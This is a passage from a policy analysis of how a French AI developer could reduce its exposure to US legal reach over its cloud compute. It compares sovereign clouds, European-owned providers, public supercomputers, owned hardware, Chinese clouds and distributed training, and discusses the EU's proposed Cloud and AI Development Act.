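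But the main weakness is legal. Suppose that each of two American clouds has a 2% chance of dropping the French developer in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a dispute over its terms of use. If those decisions are independent, the chance that both drop it in the same year is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The second cloud reduces the risk by a factor of 50. But it would not help if the United States put the developer on its sanctions list, because the listing would bind both cloud companies on the same day. A third or fourth American cloud would not help either. Using several clouds makes a developer less dependent on any one company, but it reduces dependence on a state only if at least one of the clouds is beyond that state's reach.

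A second American cloud could still give the developer some time, because companies bound by the same sanctions do not always respond the same way. Amazon was quicker than Microsoft to help Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees recover its records. A developer that kept its weights in both clouds would need only one provider to cooperate.

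## What each alternative removes and what it leaves

Cloud companies and governments now offer several kinds of computing that are supposed to be beyond the American government's reach. Each removes some legal ties to the United States but leaves others, and most have fewer accelerators than an ordinary hyperscaler.

### Sovereign clouds from American companies

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed or sold as being under the control of a particular country or region. Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. Its accounts, billing and network are separate from those of Amazon's other regions. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the European Union, and Amazon built it to keep working without a connection to the rest of the world. Some staff have access to a copy of the source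 code, so they could maintain the service by themselves.

Microsoft has two main equivalents. Its Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's existing European regions, where European employees supervise any remote access by colleagues outside Europe. Its Sovereign Private Cloud is software that customers run on their own premises, with no connection to Microsoft if necessary.

The separation makes a cut-off harder to carry out. If Amazon's design works as described, an engineer in Seattle could not simply disable the French developer's account in Brandenburg. The American government would have to order Amazon to instruct its German subsidiary to do it, and the subsidiary's managers might refuse or go to a German court. But Amazon owns the subsidiary and can replace its managers, and the subsidiary needs Amazon for new servers and software. The supply of chips also remains under American control.

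The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) dismisses services like Amazon's Brandenburg cloud in its preamble because they "do not address the core sovereignty issues", namely the reach of foreign law and the possible disruption of the service. This undervalues the time a German subsidiary could gain for the developer by resisting. By the estimates used earlier, the developer needs about two weeks to restore its live service elsewhere, so a month's resistance would be long enough. It is uncertain whether the subsidiary would resist, however, and Amazon does not publish how many accelerators the Brandenburg cloud has.

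### Microsoft's promise to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means, including in court. It also planned to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it, so that they could keep services running if Microsoft lost. Microsoft said it would write the commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, but those contracts don't cover private customers such as the French developer.

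Microsoft's record makes the first part believable. It spent more than four years fighting an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland, until Congress changed the law in 2018 and ended the case. Microsoft could keep the emails in Ireland while it argued, but a company ordered to stop a service may have to do so at once unless a court suspends the order. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon quickly, and that still took 17 days.

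The promise also concerns an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, which would be an extraordinary step. The American government is much more likely to sanction one customer. Microsoft accepts that it had to follow the sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, and it does not seem to have challenged them in court.

If Microsoft lost, its partners would have the code but would still need servers, data centres and engineers who know how to run Azure. Thousands of accelerators would be the hardest to replace. The order might also forbid Microsoft from helping with the handover. The plan could be a useful fallback for a government's email and documents, but it offers very little to a company that trains AI models.

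### Why encryption does not keep the machines on

American providers often let European customers hold their own encryption keys, which is a good defence against demands for stored data. The protection is weaker while data is being processed. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a paper from ICLE, an American research group generally sceptical of regulation, explains that a system has to decrypt data into memory before it can train or run a model on it. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken into such areas, and a cloud provider always has that access. The main designers of these processors are also American.

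If the French developer held its own encryption keys, it could stop the hyperscaler from reading its data. Even perfect encryption would not prevent a cut-off, though, because the hyperscaler can block access to the cluster without reading the files on it. The developer might then still have its keys but be unable to reach its files. A second copy of the files, stored with another company, would help more against a cut-off.

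### American technology run by a European company

Some European companies run an American provider's software in their own data centres. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, also uses Microsoft's.

The American government cannot order Google to close an account at S3NS, because Google does not run the service. In December 2025, S3NS also received SecNumCloud, France's strictest security label for clouds. The label limits foreign shareholders to 24% each and 39% in total.

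The operator still needs Google's software, and the American government could stop Google from supplying updates. The cloud would keep running for a while without them, giving the French developer months to move instead of hours, but it would gradually accumulate security flaws and fall behind Google's own service. Capacity is the bigger drawback, because these clouds mainly serve ministries, hospitals and large companies with confidential data, and none is known to rent out thousands of accelerators for training.

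### European-owned clouds

OVHcloud and Scaleway in France and Nebius in the Netherlands rent out accelerators and have no American parent. Deutsche Telekom has built a cloud for industrial AI in Munich with about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, five times as many as the French developer uses. Finding 2,000 GPUs to rent from a European company is possible, but not easy, because the American hyperscalers rent from the same companies. Nebius and Nscale have both signed large contracts with Microsoft.

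Moving to one of these clouds rules out an order to an American parent company, but the provider can still face foreign pressure. According to ICLE, an Ontario court ordered OVH to produce subscriber data from servers in France and other countries because the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The court thought France's law against such disclosures posed little risk to the company. OVH has appealed.

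The Canadian case shows that a provider becomes vulnerable wherever it does business. That case concerned data, though, and a foreign court would find it harder to make a French company stop serving a French customer. OVH also has an American subsidiary, and Nebius has data centres in the United States and shares listed in New York. Either would have a lot to lose if it defied the American government to keep one customer worth $48 million a year.

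European-owned clouds also depend on American-designed chips, and American rules could affect those in three ways.

The American government could restrict the supply of new chips. This would quickly hurt a growing cloud but barely affect installed machines. At the failure rates quoted earlier, a cluster of 2,000 GPUs has nearly 200 failures a year. If a quarter of those destroyed the GPU and nobody could replace it, the developer would still have about 93% of its cluster after three years.

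It could also restrict updates. Nvidia's GPUs need the company's drivers and other software, which export controls can cover as well. A cluster without updates would keep running, but new AI software would eventually stop supporting it, and attackers could exploit flaws that Nvidia had fixed for everyone else.

Finally, it could restrict how the owner uses the chips, as the rule of November 2026 does for data centres with large Chinese customers. If a similar rule targeted the French developer, a French cloud's existing chips would still work, but the cloud might not get any more if it kept the developer as a customer.

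A European-owned cloud gives less protection against sanctions. If the United States put the French developer on a sanctions list, European law would let the provider keep serving it, but the provider might drop the developer out of fear, as ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court.

### Public computing centres

European governments own some very large computers. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, so the French developer's training runs would need roughly 8% of it. Start-ups can apply for time on JUPITER and other public machines, often free of charge.

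A public computing centre has no American parent and little reason to fear losing American customers. But applicants compete for a fixed amount of computing time, and their jobs usually wait in a queue. This can suit a three-month training run but not a live service, which needs its machines continuously. The developer would also need a committee's approval each time it wanted to train a new model.

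The European Union plans to add up to five AI gigafactories, which are public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission wants to raise €20 billion for them, but none is known to be operating yet. Each could hold 50 clusters the size of the French developer's. Most of the chips in the gigafactories will probably be American designs, because European companies do not make comparable ones.

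### Owning the hardware

A developer that owns its machines keeps them even if a cloud company closes its account. Mistral chose to own its machines near Paris and borrowed $60,000 per GPU. At that rate, the 880 or so newer GPUs that could replace the French developer's rented H100s would cost at least $53 million, slightly more than a year's rent for the H100s. The developer would also pay for electricity, space and engineers, and it would bear the loss if the chips quickly became outdated.

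A developer with its own GPUs could rent space for them in an existing data centre rather than wait years for a new building. But two of the largest data-centre landlords in Frankfurt and Paris, Equinix and Digital Realty, are American and would have to stop serving a tenant on the American sanctions list. A developer that rented from either company would still depend on an American supplier.

If the developer owned its machines, the limits on new chips, updates and use would still affect them, as they affect a European cloud's. But the developer would decide whether to keep them running, so a cloud company could no longer drop it to protect its other business.

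### Chinese clouds and chips

Alibaba has a cloud region in Frankfurt, and Huawei has one in Ireland. A developer that moved to either would no longer depend on an American operator, but it would depend on a Chinese company, subject to Chinese law, to keep its machines running. China also has export controls, and its courts would give a foreign customer little protection against the government. If the Chinese cloud used Nvidia chips, the American government could still restrict their supply.

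Huawei designs its own Ascend accelerators, but they may still be subject to American law. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that companies anywhere in the world might break American export rules by using them, because they were probably designed or made with American technology without permission. China would strongly object to that claim, and BIS could hardly enforce it there. A French company with American investors and customers would have to take it more seriously.

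Moving to a Chinese cloud would also be technically difficult, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Ascend chips. A Chinese cloud might be useful for hosting the live service in an emergency, but it would mostly add dependence on a second state's law rather than reduce dependence on the first.

### Training spread over many sites

The developer could also split its training among several providers. This is impractical with ordinary training because the GPUs exchange results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and continue.

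The saving is easy to see for a model with one trillion parameters. If the software compresses each site's changes to one byte per parameter, the site has to send 1 terabyte, which takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. Suppose a training step takes one minute. Exchanging after every step would more than double the training time:

60 s + 80 s = 140 s per step

Exchanging after every 100 steps would add little more than 1%:

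(100 × 60 s) + 80 s = 6,080 s per 100 steps

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the final model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. Each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model and the data structures used to train it, about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would fill 200 of them and leave no room for the computation itself. Training could therefore be split across four sites with 500 GPUs each, but not across ten sites with 200 each.

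In an early demonstration in 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. Machines could join and leave during the run, and they spent about 83% of their time computing. The run used roughly 6 × 10²² operations, nearly 200 times fewer than the French developer's 90-day run.

The most valuable feature of distributed training against a cut-off is that it can continue after losing a site. If the operator of one of four equal sites closed the developer's account, training could continue at three-quarters of its speed. But spreading the work helps against American law only if non-American companies run some of the sites, and even four European clouds would all need American-designed chips.

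### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Union may soon decide which of these services count as sovereign. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on June 3, 2026. It is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree on the text, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

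Members of the Parliament presented a report on the proposal on November 11 (Euronews, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). They want the proposal to give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its companies compete abroad (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). Even after both institutions agree, the law would not apply until a year after it entered into force.

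The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", using the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Europeans and most foreigners | A European company, with data centres and data in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Europeans and most foreigners | Staff in the EU, and measures to prevent foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | An independent auditor |
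| 3 | Europeans, or companies from a country the Commission has approved | Staff who are EU citizens | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Europeans only | No effective foreign control over the software | An independent auditor |

Public bodies would have to buy services rated at least level 1. Each member state would assess which public activities matter to "public order", such as defence, policing and parts of health care and energy, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. A public body could make an exception if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. The Commission expects about 70% of public uses to stay at level 1, according to Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). It expects levels 3 and 4 to cover about 10%, according to ICLE. That leaves about 20% for level 2.

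The dispute over American sovereign clouds will largely be about how to read level 2, which requires a provider with a foreign parent to show that it has prevented any possible disruption by a foreign state. Under a strict reading, no subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft could show this, since its parent can always replace its managers. Separate staff and a copy of the code might be enough under a lenient one. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, thinks level 2 leaves room for the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds, even though the proposal's preamble is very critical of them.

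The law would do little for the French developer directly, because private companies could still rent from anyone. It might matter if the developer wanted to sell its model to the government as an online service. If this service counted as a cloud service, the hyperscaler would probably count as a subcontractor, and levels 3 and 4 forbid subcontractors under foreign control.

None of the levels covers hardware. A European-owned cloud that ran entirely on Nvidia chips could reach level 3, although the American government could stop it from buying more of them. Level 4 would be much harder to reach, because it bars foreign companies from having effective control over the software, and Nvidia's GPUs need Nvidia's own drivers. Open Future wants the assessment to include critical hardware. That would make the labels more accurate, but with today's chips it might mean that no AI cloud could qualify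 for the higher ones.

### The dispute over ownership

Supporters of ownership rules argue that a parent company can undo any technical or organisational protection its subsidiary sets up. The European Commission similarly found that strict enforcement of data protection law "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes", and that keeping data in Europe solved only part of the problem. A trade group of European cloud companies uses the term "sovereignty washing" for services that put a European brand on an American cloud. Its members would gain customers if the law excluded those services.

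The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google and have an interest in the outcome, calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it would fragment the market (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while complaints of discrimination come mostly from outside the EU. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, expects the sovereignty levels to be among the most disputed issues in the negotiations (*The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026).

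ICLE makes the more substantial case against ownership rules. It argues that a foreign state can sanction a European cloud directly, cut off its banks or stop its suppliers, whoever owns it. If critical services all moved to a few European clouds, a failure at one would do more damage. ICLE also thinks that a vetted citizen of an allied country is safer than an unvetted EU citizen. It would replace the ownership and citizenship tests with customer-held keys, staff vetting, migration plans and the ability to run on several clouds.

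ICLE accepts that European ownership helps in one situation, when a foreign parent orders its subsidiary to stop a service, but considers this a small part of the risk. For the French developer, this situation is the largest part of the risk, because the hyperscaler could close its account within hours, while restrictions on chips would take months or years to have the same effect. The proposed alternatives also work better for data than for hardware, since a migration plan is worth having but cannot supply 2,000 GPUs.

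Level 3 has an exception for approved countries, but the United States would struggle to qualify. An approved country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or obey sanctions that European law does not recognise, and none that impede the supply of advanced technology. The United States appears to fail both tests because of its sanctions and chip controls. ICLE finds this inconsistent, because the EU moved to join an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies against China on the same day it proposed the law.

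ICLE would rather distinguish allies from adversaries. The proposal already partly does this at level 1, its lowest level, which excludes providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. The proposal names no country, but Chinese rules impose such a duty, so Chinese clouds would probably fail level 1 while American ones would pass.

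### Independence or managed interdependence

The argument about ownership reflects two views of what Europe should aim for. Supporters of independence want Europe to have its own clouds and eventually its own chips, so that no foreign government can interrupt important services. Supporters of managed interdependence think this is unrealistic. They want Europe to keep using American technology, make it safer, and become important enough to the United States that neither side could cut off the other without doing itself too much harm.

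The best evidence for pursuing independence is that milder policies have not reduced reliance on foreign clouds. According to the European Commission, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign hyperscalers have more than 70%. The United States has also used sanctions against a court in the Netherlands and withdrawn two AI models from allied users overnight.

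CADA is a modest attempt at independence. It aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17% to 25% a year, while worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure grew 55% in the latest year. The proposal would also give favoured status to data centre projects without requiring European owners, so American hyperscalers could build much of the new capacity. In tenders for innovative services, public buyers would give at most 15 of 120 points for a bidder's contribution to the European industry.

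Public demand is small as well. In April 2026 the Commission awarded a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services to four providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. That would pay the French developer's rent for about four years, but Anthropic spends more than €180 million on computing in two weeks.

Europe's dependence on American hardware is the best evidence for managed interdependence. Europe cannot currently replace American accelerators, and ICLE expects the EU's plans for its own advanced chips to produce results only in the 2030s. Under a trade understanding with the United States, the EU is expected to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, enough for about 670,000 GPUs at Mistral's figure of $60,000 each. The American government has also shown that it cares about its companies' foreign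 sales. For example, it let them keep supplying software to the International Criminal Court after sanctioning the court.

ICLE wants Europe to gain leverage by hosting so many data centres that cutting Europe off would harm the United States. To build them, Europe would first have to solve its shortage of grid connections, which the proposal's 12-month limit on permits does not cover.

Leverage of this kind would make the American government hesitate to cut off a whole continent, but it would protect a single company much less. If the French developer's account were closed, the United States would lose one customer, and every data centre in Europe would stay open. For the leverage to protect the developer, European governments would have to treat an order against it as an attack on all of them, and they have been reluctant even to activate the blocking statute for the court in The Hague.

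Neither policy will protect the French developer in the next few years, so the developer has to combine the alternatives available now. Its cheapest useful step is to store its weights and checkpoints with a European company. It could then move its live service to a European-owned cloud, where 400 H100s would cost about $9.6 million a year at October's price, and keep renting the other 1,600 in Frankfurt. A cut-off would interrupt training, but the developer would still have customers and income while it looked for another cluster.

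The table applies each alternative to the developer's 2,000 H100s. The developer remains a French company in every case, and American sanctions against it could make the European providers unwilling to serve it as well.

| Alternative | State where it is located | Operator's state | State with authority through the chips | What the American government could still do | AI capacity today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
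| Ordinary American cloud in Frankfurt | Germany | United States | United States | Have the account closed within hours | Enough |
| American company's sovereign cloud | Germany | Germany, with an American parent | United States | Have the parent close the account, perhaps after a delay | Not published |
| American technology run by a French company | France | France | United States | Stop software updates and new chips | Probably too little |
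| French-owned cloud | France | France | United States | Restrict new chips and threaten the provider's American business | Possibly enough, if the developer signs a long contract |
| Public supercomputer | Germany | Germany | United States | Restrict new chips and updates | Enough for some training runs, but unsuitable for a live service |
| Own machines in a French-owned building | France | France | United States | Restrict new chips, parts and updates | Enough, for at least $53 million |
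| Chinese cloud in Frankfurt | Germany | China | United States | Restrict new chips, while China could have the account closed | Unclear |
| Training spread over European-owned clouds | Several EU states | Several EU states | United States | Restrict new chips at every site | Possibly enough, for training only |
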